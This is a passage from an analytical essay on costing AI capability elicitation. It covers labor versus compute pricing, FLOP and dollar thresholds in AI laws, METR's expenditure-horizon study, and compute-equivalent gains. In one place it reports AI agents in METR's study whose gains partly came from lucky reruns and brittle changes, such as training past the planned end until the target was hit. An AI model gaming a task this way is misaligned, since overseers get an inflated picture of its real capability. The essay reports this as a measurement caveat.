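A weakness of the hedonic index, and of any index based on capability, is that it depends on how far apart two models are, as well as which is better. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models stayed almost identical, but under two of the three statistical methods the estimated annual rate fell by 0.40 to 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, about as much as the main estimate of 0.51. Evaluators should not apply any inference index to the labor part of a budget, because applying one to the whole $400,000 would also divide the cost of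 engineers by 13.

The remaining option is to report physical quantities, each with its price and the date of that price. In the $121,000 example, the quantities are 480 engineer-hours, 3,000 GPU-hours and about 62 billion tokens, 96% of them from the cache. A reader in 2028 can then reprice each item or apply an index. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish resource data for a similar reason, since without it nobody can separate technical progress from higher spending.

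With this remedy, the claim about the attacker becomes "this attack took more than 480 hours and 62 billion tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol", which stays true when prices change. A better model could still make the claim irrelevant, because an attacker might need far fewer tokens with it. Evaluators should therefore name the model beside the quantities and test the claim again when a substantially better model becomes available.

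### FLOP and dollar thresholds in law

Lawmakers face the same choice of unit when they decide which AI models a law should cover:

| Law or bill | Operations used in training | Dollar test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (presumption of high-impact capabilities) | more than 10^25 | none |
| California's SB 1047, final text, vetoed in 2024 | more than 10^26 | and a training cost above $100 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | more than 10^26 | and a compute cost above $100 million |
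| California's SB 53 (2025), and the RAISE Act after later amendments | more than 10^26 | none for the model, but stricter duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |

SB 1047 used a form of dated dollars, in which developers would have calculated the cost of training from average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training. The bill would also have adjusted its $100 million threshold each year for inflation, using California's consumer price index. Consumer prices usually rise while the price of a FLOP falls, so this adjustment would have moved the threshold further from the cost of the compute it was meant to track.

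The price of a FLOP determines whether the dollar test makes any difference. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours, which cost $190 million at the October transaction price and about $310 million at Nebius's new rate. At either price, any model that passes the FLOP test also passes the $100 million test.

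If FLOP get 30% cheaper each year, the cost of 10^26 FLOP drops below $100 million in about two years starting from the lower figure, or three from the higher. After that, the dollar test determines which runs are covered by a law that requires both tests. One year later, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP without being covered, and two years later, about 2 × 10^26. The choice of price would also start to affect which runs are covered. For example, a run that cost $90 million at transaction prices would cost about $116 million at advertised rates.

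Cheaper hardware doesn't loosen a threshold set only in FLOP, but the threshold still doesn't hold capability constant. As algorithms improve, new models trained with 10^26 FLOP become more capable each year, and so do new models below the threshold. Correcting for this would require counting effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Cheaper hardware also brings more small developers over a fixed FLOP threshold. This is the main argument for a dollar test, which exempts organizations that spend little. SB 53 protects them by reserving its strictest duties for developers with large revenues, so compute prices don't affect its definition of a covered model.

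The legislature's version of the RAISE Act also had a threshold set only in dollars. It covered a model made by distillation, meaning trained on another model's outputs, if the original was a covered model and the compute for the new one cost more than $5 million. If the price of a FLOP fell 30% a year, a developer could use twice as much compute after two years and still stay under that limit.

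## Adding engineer time to compute

The $121,000 in the earlier example is $72,000 of engineer time plus $49,000 of compute. The sum is the amount spent, but it measures effort only if engineer time and compute can replace each other at the ratio of their market prices, or if the team used the cheapest mix of the two.

### A $100,000 budget split two ways

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common one to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

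E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute, L is labor, E is effective effort, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a team that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by about σ%.

When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes and E is the average of K and L. When σ is 1, E is the square root of K × L. When σ is 0.5, E is 2KL/(K + L), and when σ is 0, E is simply the smaller of the two. The table applies the formula to a $100,000 budget, with K and L in thousands of dollars:

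| Elasticity | $50,000 labor, $50,000 compute | $10,000 labor, $90,000 compute | Evenly split budget that does as much as the 10/90 team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50 | 50 | $100,000 |
| 2.58 | 50 | 42 | $85,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | $60,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 18 | $36,000 |
| 0 | 50 | 10 | $20,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the 10/90 team wasted most of its money. An extra dollar of engineer time would have helped it 81 times as much as an extra dollar of compute.

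The same formula gives different scores to the two $121,000 teams from earlier, one with 480 engineer-hours and the other with 80 hours and 6,000 more runs, unless engineer time and compute are perfect substitutes. In that case, both score 60.5. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, they score 59 and 36, and with 0.5, they score 58 and 22.

The 50/50 split is the most efficient because labor and compute are assumed to have equal weights. If elicitation worked best with 10% labor, the 10/90 team would be the most efficient and the balanced team would be spending too much on engineers.

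### When the cheapest mix rescues the total

A dollar total can still track effort when engineer time and compute are poor substitutes, provided each team has found its cheapest mix. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, the last dollar spent on each input then adds the same amount of effective effort, because otherwise the team could gain by moving a dollar from one input to another. If doubling every input also doubles effective effort, using 1% more of an input raises effective effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. For a team that spends 60% of its budget on labor, 1% more engineer time adds 0.6%. So if two teams face the same prices and each uses its cheapest mix, the team that spends more also exerts more effort.

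If a team does not minimize its costs, its spending shares reflect only what it believed about the value of each input. Evaluation teams may miss the cheapest mix because they have a fixed number of engineers and a deadline a few weeks away, or free credits that they can spend only on inference.

The cheapest mix of engineer time and compute also changes as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and it could be very different after only six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

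### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If a company minimizes its costs, then

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where H is human labor, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of a line through the data is an estimate of σ. They had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

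The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58 when K was the plain quantity of research compute, which makes the two good substitutes. When K was instead the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its latest model, the estimate was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

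Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute substitutes easily for labor. But models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept paying for experiments.

Checks with other samples and methods gave elasticities of 0.89 to 2.77 for plain compute and −0.77 to 0.13 for experiments. The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity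 if the true ratio were constant, but it would if the ratio changed over the years. Whitfill and Wu warn that their result for experiments in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Other work mostly assumes or borrows a value for the elasticity of substitution. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 between scientists and compute in its main model. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI in developing economies, cites an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labor in the United States, but cautions that the estimate is for traditional equipment, not AI.

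None of these estimates covers elicitation. Whitfill and Wu's data describe whole companies adjusting over years, while an elicitation team has a few people and a few weeks. Which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions fits elicitation better probably depends on how much a useful test costs. If short, cheap runs reveal most of a scaffold's faults, an engineer who reads transcripts carefully can save thousands of runs, and labor replaces compute fairly well. If the only informative test is a full run on a very long task, an engineer's skill can't shorten it. AISI's simulated network is such a task, and a team that could afford only runs below 30 million tokens would never see a success.

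To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would use AI labor in place of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The first design suits elicitation better than it suits most research, because an elicitation project lasts weeks and ends in a score.

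### METR's expenditure horizon

A study METR published in July 2026 is the most complete example of pricing labor, tokens and experiments together. It measures ability at AI research rather than elicitation effort, but METR had to solve the same accounting problem. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human, each given that amount, make the same progress on a task. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

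The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first had to estimate how much engineer time human progress had taken. It interviewed two people who had set 25 of the records and asked about six in detail. Those six had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. For the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussions and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. Claude's total for the six known records was about 37% too low, so METR multiplied all of Claude's estimates by 1.58 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.62).

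The result was about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. By the same method, the whole contest took about 1,650 hours, worth roughly $250,000.

These hours include failed ideas, which took up most of the contributors' time. One record took 25 hours, about 20 of which went to exploration that mostly led nowhere. The figure leaves out GPU costs, but this matters little because the two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or about $300 per record, compared with roughly $3,600 of labor. Leaving out background thinking matters more. One contributor had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of their 18 records. METR's average for the six detailed records was 24 hours, so counting the background work could double the estimated cost of human progress.

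For the agents, METR took the record from March 2026, a time of 85.56 seconds, and gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve it. The budget covered both model calls and GPU time, and each agent had constant access to 32 H100s. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have made the agents look 3 to 10 times cheaper. METR thinks its setup wasted experiments, but it doubts that a more efficient one would change the horizons dramatically, because the agents had nearly stopped making progress by the time they reached those horizons.

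Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will partly be keeping the luckiest. To check the agents' results, METR reran each solution reported as an improvement at least 40 times. All the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave them horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 with a speedup of about 1%.

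Some of those gains still came from poor engineering. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two leading models' ideas good enough to accept, but the accepted ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected several changes as brittle, such as one that kept training past the planned end until the model hit the target. METR's horizons still include the rejected changes. Elicitation teams run the same risk when they try many scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, because the best score may come from luck or quirks of those tasks.

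The study's horizons are already out of date. The Decoder notes that the study leaves out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, all released after the models METR tested.

### Which wage to use

METR reran its comparison with a lower and a higher price for human progress. The second column below gives the wage that each price implies if a 1% speedup takes 16 hours:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Implied hourly wage | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
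|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $63 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $156 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $625 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold rise in the human price lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and GPT-5.5's 59-fold. The models' ranking reverses at the lowest price, where the lines cross after less than $200 of spending. The agents have barely started by then, so small early gains determine the ranking.

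METR argues that its method is robust to errors in the human price, because the speedup at the crossing point should change less than the dollar figure. The table supports this if human progress costs more than METR thinks, but not if it costs much less. For Opus 4.8, the speedup at the crossing point (the horizon divided by the price of 1%) is 0.12% at the lowest price, 1.3% at the middle price and 1.4% at the highest.

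The wage is a judgment. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to $300,000 a year, which METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up only 40% of total pay at leading AI companies. On that assumption, total pay would be $750,000 a year, or $375 an hour, and a 1% speedup would cost $6,000. On the other hand, the contributors were working on a public contest, and one used free GPU time to avoid spending money. The $150 is an estimate of what it would cost to hire somebody like them.

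The right wage for elicitation work depends on the comparison. Someone comparing two evaluation teams should use the market wage of professional scaffold builders for both. For a misuser with programming skill, hours are more informative than dollars, because they may pay nothing for their own labor but have limited time. A hiring cost of $72,000 would overstate the money they need and hide that limit.

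### Why agents' returns flatten sooner

If an agent beats a human on a $1,000 budget, it might seem that running it twice would beat a human on $2,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it often doesn't. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A human can reach every apple, and an agent can reach only those below a certain height, though it picks those faster. In their formula,

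share of apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Agent spending appears only in the first term, so increasing it doesn't help find the apples beyond the agent's reach.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as the human does (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000). With each working alone, the agent has picked 38% of the apples after $3,000 and the human has picked 26%. After $6,000, the agent has picked 40% and the human 45%. Doubling the budget adds 2 percentage points for the agent and 19 for the human.

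The best plan in this model is to spend on the agent until another dollar spent on it would add no more than a dollar spent on people, and then to spend only on people. With these numbers, the switch comes at about $1,800. A $6,000 budget divided this way achieves 56% of the possible improvement, compared with 40% or 45% if all of it goes to only one of the two. So the total alone doesn't show how much improvement to expect.

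An agent's return also depends on what earlier agents have done, since it will find little to improve if they have already made the easy improvements. METR's starting record already contained some AI-written improvements, which probably shortened the horizons METR measured. Likewise, $10,000 of agent time buys less improvement on a scaffold that agents have already tuned than on one that only people have worked on.

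Agents' share of spending can also be a misleading measure of their contribution. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) shows that when a company spends the optimal amount on an input, the ratio of spending to value equals the elasticity of value to spending. If 1% more spending on agents adds only 0.2% to the value they produce, each dollar spent on them comes with $5 of value, compared with $1.25 for humans if their elasticity is 0.8. Agents could therefore be a small part of an elicitation bill and still account for much of the result. This assumes that the contributions of agents and people add up, a stronger assumption than in the apple model, where both can pick the low apples.

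### Other ways to compare an agent with a human

The expenditure horizon is one of several measures that use the same two curves, the agent's score and the human's score at each level of spending. In a later review, METR lists the main alternatives and says that spending should ideally include every cost, such as the cost of experiments:

| Measure | What it reports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
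| Score at a fixed budget | The agent's score after a set amount of spending | The score is still rising |
| Score at the plateau | The score once more spending adds almost nothing | The score never levels off |
| Cost of a fixed score | The least spending that reaches a chosen score | The agent can't reach it |
| Returns to spending | The gain from a given percentage rise in the budget | The curve has no regular shape |
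| Score adjusted for cost | The score after subtracting the value of the money | People disagree about what a point is worth |
| Time horizon | The length of human task that the agent completes half the time | Partial progress matters |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent matches or beats a human | The agent is ahead at every budget |
| Expenditure saving | The largest gap between the human's cost and the agent's cost for the same result | The gap keeps growing with the budget |
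| Relative cost | The human's cost divided by the agent's for one score | The ratio changes with the score |

In the apple example, the expenditure horizon is about $5,100, where the agent and the human have each picked 40% of the apples. The largest saving comes at a third of the apples, which the agent picks for about $1,800 and a human would pick for about $4,100. The saving there is $2,300 and the relative cost is 2.3. Someone who treated the horizon as a recommended budget for the agent would overspend by $3,300.

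All these measures compare an agent alone with a human alone, but in most elicitation, engineers use models to write code and read transcripts. METR expects a sensible combination of human and agent work to beat either alone, but it cites evidence that people with AI help have sometimes done worse than people without it.

### Are agents getting more expensive per hour?

Replacing engineers with tokens would stop saving money if the price of agents' work rose to match human wages. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the price may be rising toward that level. He used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) against the money it is allowed to spend on each task. Dividing the money by the length gives an hourly cost.

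At its cheapest point, each model cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with about $120 an hour for METR's human engineers. The hourly cost is far higher near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but he doubts the OpenAI figures because METR estimated them from the prices of an older model.

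In METR's records of individual runs, successful runs on tasks near a model's horizon cost about 3% of what a human would charge, and that share has not risen from one leading model to the next. Critics of Ord's calculation say it gives a different result because it divides a spending limit by a task length. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes on much longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

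The 3% counts only successes. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, each success costs 6%, which is still tiny. Failures cost much more than that for some reasoning models, but including them still produces no upward trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, and that the price of reaching any given level of ability drops rapidly afterward.

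The critics have the better case on whether agents are becoming too expensive to compete with human workers, but Ord's figures are closer to what an elicitation team spends. The team wants the highest score a model can reach, so it has to set a high limit and pay for the long, failed and unnecessary runs that reveal where the plateau is. A budget of 3% of human cost will run out well before the team finds the plateau.

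### When models write the scaffold

So far the labor term has meant people. In Zhang and He's work, a model wrote the scaffold, and its work appeared on the bill as tokens. Whitfill and Wu represent this by adding AI labor to human labor:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

K_inf is the inference compute spent on AI workers, A is the efficiency of the algorithms that run them, and c is the compute needed to run one worker. The formula assumes that an AI worker can fully replace a human one, but in the apple-picking model this is not true for the harder improvements.

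An elicitation budget may now include tokens for a model to rewrite a scaffold, which replaces engineer time, and tokens to test the scaffold it has just written, which does not. Providers charge the same price for both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly separates the inference that runs automated researchers from the compute that their experiments use, and notes that the experiments could be a strong complement to research labor.

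Suppose that in the $121,000 example an agent does 400 of the 480 hours of engineering work and costs $5,000, including its own trial runs. The total cost falls to $66,000, and the share spent on engineers falls from 60% to 18%. If the agent's scaffold is as good as the engineers' would have been, the model under test receives the same elicitation for little more than half the money. A policymaker who compared the two totals would wrongly conclude that the second evaluation was much less thorough.

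Valuing the agent's work at the $60,000 engineers would have charged is reasonable for a first pass over a new scaffold, where agents clear the easy faults. It doesn't work for a second pass, because the agent's next $5,000 will probably find much less, while another 400 engineer-hours might still find about as much as before. METR's figures for experiment costs are another reason for caution, since an agent that saves $60,000 in wages can run up a large GPU or inference bill while it searches.

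Cheap labor can also make compute the bottleneck. In the production function above, a team with $50,000 of compute and $50,000 of labor has an effective effort of 50. If AI workers multiply its labor by ten at no extra cost, effort rises to 275 if labor and compute are perfect substitutes, 158 if their elasticity of substitution is 1, and 91 if it is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, effort stays below 100 however much labor the team adds, because the team doesn't have enough compute to test all the ideas its workers produce.

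Elicitation may be among the first tasks where models replace engineers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and they name elicitation as an example. Cunningham and Shetty make a similar guess about prompts and scaffolds. To keep its records comparable through this change, a team can separately log human hours, tokens used for building, and tokens used for testing.

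The change matters most for misusers who have money but can't program. They could not easily buy that skill before, because hiring a programmer takes contacts, trust and time. If a model can write a competent scaffold for a few hundred dollars, they may not need to hire a programmer, and a threat assessment that treats engineering skill as their main limit will be out of date.

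## Measuring a gain in extra training compute

A dollar total measures what a team spent. An evaluator can also estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement in the model. Davidson and colleagues proposed this measure, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), in their 2023 survey of post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would have.

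They wanted a unit that works for any test. Ten more points on mathematics problems may be a much bigger improvement than ten more points on a general-knowledge quiz, but training compute raises scores on almost every test, so it can serve as a common scale. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
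3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide the two amounts of compute: CEG = C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, meaning they choose the model size and amount of training text that reach a given score with the least compute.

The third step is usually the difficult one, because nobody has trained the larger model. Suppose a team's work has a CEG of 8 on a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. Without that work, a model would need another 7 × 10^25 FLOP of training to do as well, which would cost about $130 million at the October 2026 transaction price for H100s. The team itself might have spent $20,000 on its work.

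### From points to a multiple

If a plain model's score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in training compute, then

p = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where a is a constant. An enhancement that adds d points raises the score to p + d. To match it, the plain model needs compute C′ such that

a + b × log₁₀(C′) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + d

Subtracting the terms in a and C from both sides leaves b × log₁₀(C′/C) = d, so

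CEG = C′/C = 10^(d/b)

The first section described two hypothetical teams that spent the same amount on the same model. One fixed a bug in the scaffold and raised the score from 20% to 45%, and the other built a debate procedure that raised it to 24%. If plain models gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute (b = 10), the CEG is 10^2.5, or about 316, for the bug fix and 10^0.4, or about 2.5, for the debate procedure. If b is 15, the CEGs are about 46 and 1.8. Because b is in the exponent, halving it squares the CEG, so an error in b matters little for small gains and a great deal for large ones.

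Davidson and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment by Lightman and colleagues (2023) on verifiers. A verifier is a second model that rates candidate answers so that the best one can be submitted. Developers usually train it by checking only whether each final answer is right (outcome supervision). Lightman and colleagues instead had people check every step of the reasoning (process supervision), and the resulting verifier scored about 8 points higher on a mathematics test.

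To find out what 8 points are worth in compute, Davidson and colleagues looked at a larger model that had taken roughly 200 times as much compute to pretrain. With outcome supervision, it scored 72% and the smaller model 52%. So 200 times the compute was worth 20 points, and 8 points were worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

This is the same formula with b = 20/log₁₀(200), or about 8.7 points per tenfold increase.

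The estimate depends on only two models and a rough ratio of their compute. The CEG would be 6.3 if the ratio were 100 and 11 if it were 400. An error in the scores would matter about as much, since a gain of 10 points instead of 8 would make the CEG 14.

The fine-tuning used only about 0.001% of pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning. At five seconds a label, that would take about 1,100 hours, more than twice the engineer time in the $121,000 example. The CEG of 8 does not include the cost of this labeling.

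### Reading off a lower bound

Many papers don't test enough models to show how scores rise with compute. A CEG can still have a lower bound if a small model with the enhancement beats a larger plain model from the same family. The plain model would need more than the larger model's compute to match the small one, so

CEG > C(larger plain model) / C(small enhanced model)

In one of the survey's examples, a model with about 6 billion parameters and a verifier solved more word problems than a plain fine-tuned model with 175 billion. Both had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The larger model had used about 26 times as much, so the verifier's CEG is above 26, though the comparison doesn't show by how much. In cases where the smaller model fell slightly short of the larger one, Davidson and colleagues used the compute ratio as a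 rough estimate of the CEG instead of a lower bound.

If a paper tested plain models of at least three sizes, Davidson and colleagues could fit a line and read off C′. This method gave their least plausible numbers. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning its PaLM model on carefully cleaned scientific text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which gives a CEG above 67. The fitted line gave 1,700 for the same result, and 1.2 million when Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high and suspected that the plain models don't improve along a straight line.

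### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They collected published results for a range of techniques, usually from the paper that introduced each one, and estimated its CEG and how much compute it needed. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | CEG on the relevant tests | Basis of the estimate | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
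| Verifier that rates 100 answers | above 26 | A 6B model beat a 175B model | about 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | above 20 | A 6.7B model beat the 175B GPT-3 | about 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | about 13 | More fine-tuning data helped more than 13 times the parameters | about 0.01% |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 | A 13B model roughly matched ChatGPT | about 2.5% |
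| Process supervision of a verifier | about 8 | Log-linear formula | about 0.001% |
| Training and selection methods for code (AlphaCode) | about 6 | A 300M model beat a 1B model | about 0.45% |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned science text (Minerva) | about 5 | Line fitted to plain models | about 10% |

Most techniques had a CEG above 5 and some were above 20. A summary of the survey gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of pretraining compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Some techniques also made the model more expensive to run, which the last column doesn't include.

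Techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either for fine-tuning or for running the model, but the table shows many exceptions. For example, Minerva's fine-tuning used a share of pretraining compute about 10,000 times as large as process supervision's, but produced a smaller compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

The survey counts only compute because, Davidson and colleagues explain, it is easy to calculate and matters for some governance questions. Counting only compute makes the techniques look cheaper than they were, since people also had to write the tools, collect the demonstrations and label the data. Dividing a technique's CEG by its compute in this table would give the gain per unit of compute, but a ranking by gain per dollar could be quite different.

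### When the baseline is wrong

The accuracy of a CEG depends on the plain models used to estimate C′. Ideally, these would belong to the same family as the enhanced model and differ from it only in training compute. But Toolformer's base model and GPT-3 had different training data, and Orca and ChatGPT also differ in more than compute. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues guessed that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and used a middle value of about 10.

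They reply that this problem affects only two of their 13 estimates. That is fair for the survey as a whole, but newer work suggests that it can be serious for an individual estimate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that when pretrained models come from different families, one trained with more compute often scores below one trained with less. A small enhanced model can therefore beat a larger plain model just because the larger one is weak for its size, and the "lower bound" will then be too high.

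The best scores developers reached after post-training rose much more steadily with compute, so an evaluator could fit the baseline to those scores instead. The CEG would then measure what the evaluator's work adds to a model that has already had good post-training, which is closer to what most elicitation teams want to know.

Comparisons within a model family can also be misleading if the developer didn't train the models compute-optimally. Google trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, which was too few for the largest model, with 540 billion parameters. That model therefore scored lower than its compute allowed, which made extra compute look less useful and the enhancements look better. If undertraining halved b, the formula above would give a CEG of 9 when the true value was 3.

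Davidson and colleagues acknowledged this bias and checked its effect. They had estimated that asking PaLM to reason step by step gave a CEG of about 9 on several tests. They repeated the estimate with data on newer models, which were probably closer to optimal, and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless. Some of the drop was probably because most of the new tests involved less mathematics than the original ones.

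An experimenter who trains the models can avoid both problems by using a single training run as the baseline. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) fits a curve to the baseline model's loss (its error at predicting text) over the course of training. The curve gives the number of training steps the baseline needs to reach a variant's loss, and dividing that number by the baseline's total steps gives a compute ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the baseline would have needed twice as much training to match the variant, and a ratio of 0.1 means that the variant only matches the baseline a tenth of the way through its training. The baseline and the variants share their data and design, but few evaluators can train models.

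### When the gain depends on scale

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) has two reasonable definitions. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. They note that one could equally ask how much less compute the enhanced model would need to match the plain one. The answers agree if the enhancement adds the same number of points at every scale, and otherwise differ.

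Suppose that a plain model gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and an enhanced model gains 15:

| | Trained with 10^24 FLOP | Trained with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model's score | 20 | 30 |
| Enhanced model's score | 25 | 40 |
| Extra compute the plain model needs to match the enhanced one | 3.2× | 10× |
| Compute the enhanced model saves while matching the plain one | 2.2× | 4.6× |

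At 10^25 FLOP, one definition gives a value more than twice as large as the other. Both values also change with scale, so neither is a fixed property of the enhancement.

Davidson and colleagues respond by using only the extra-compute definition. They measure each technique at the scale used in its original paper and do not extrapolate to larger models. They acknowledge that, because these scales differ, comparisons between techniques would be biased if gains generally grow with scale. Some of their examples do work better on larger models.

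Researchers who study training algorithms have since examined the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes improvements that shift the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute from those that change its slope. Only a shift gives the same gain at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function, f(C), using the savings definition, in which the better algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the older one does with C.

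The function can change quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses that paper's example of switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind today's language models. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP.

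Other techniques help less as models grow. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) is close to the controlled experiment that Davidson and colleagues asked for. It tests base models with and without retrieval, which lets a model look up passages of text while answering. It fits an S-shaped curve to the plain models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and uses the curve to estimate how many times as much pretraining compute each model would need to match its retrieval score without retrieval. This multiple fell as the models grew, to 2.88 at the largest scale.

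Some improvements hardly depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls these compute-independent and gives the example of layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. It helped both small networks in 2016 and later, larger ones. An evaluator can't assume that a scaffold belongs in this group, so a CEG measured on a small open model may be much too high or too low for a leading model with thousands of times the compute.

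### Choosing tests and combining techniques

Researchers who introduce a technique have reasons to report the tests on which it does best. Estimating a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also requires a comparison with a larger model that lacks the technique, and researchers are more likely to publish that comparison if it is flattering. Davidson and colleagues reply that individual estimates are noisy but informative in aggregate, and that experiments could identify the most misleading ones so that others can correct or exclude them.

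Averaging removes random errors, but not errors in the same direction, such as those from selective reporting. The survey's method adds slightly to this bias because it keeps the highest ratio when a test has several pairs of models to compare. If scores were exact, the highest of several lower bounds would still be a lower bound, but with noisy scores it may just come from the luckiest comparison. However, many of the survey's figures are lower bounds, so the true gains could be larger. The survey is better evidence that cheap techniques can match the effect of several times the training compute than it is for any particular multiple.

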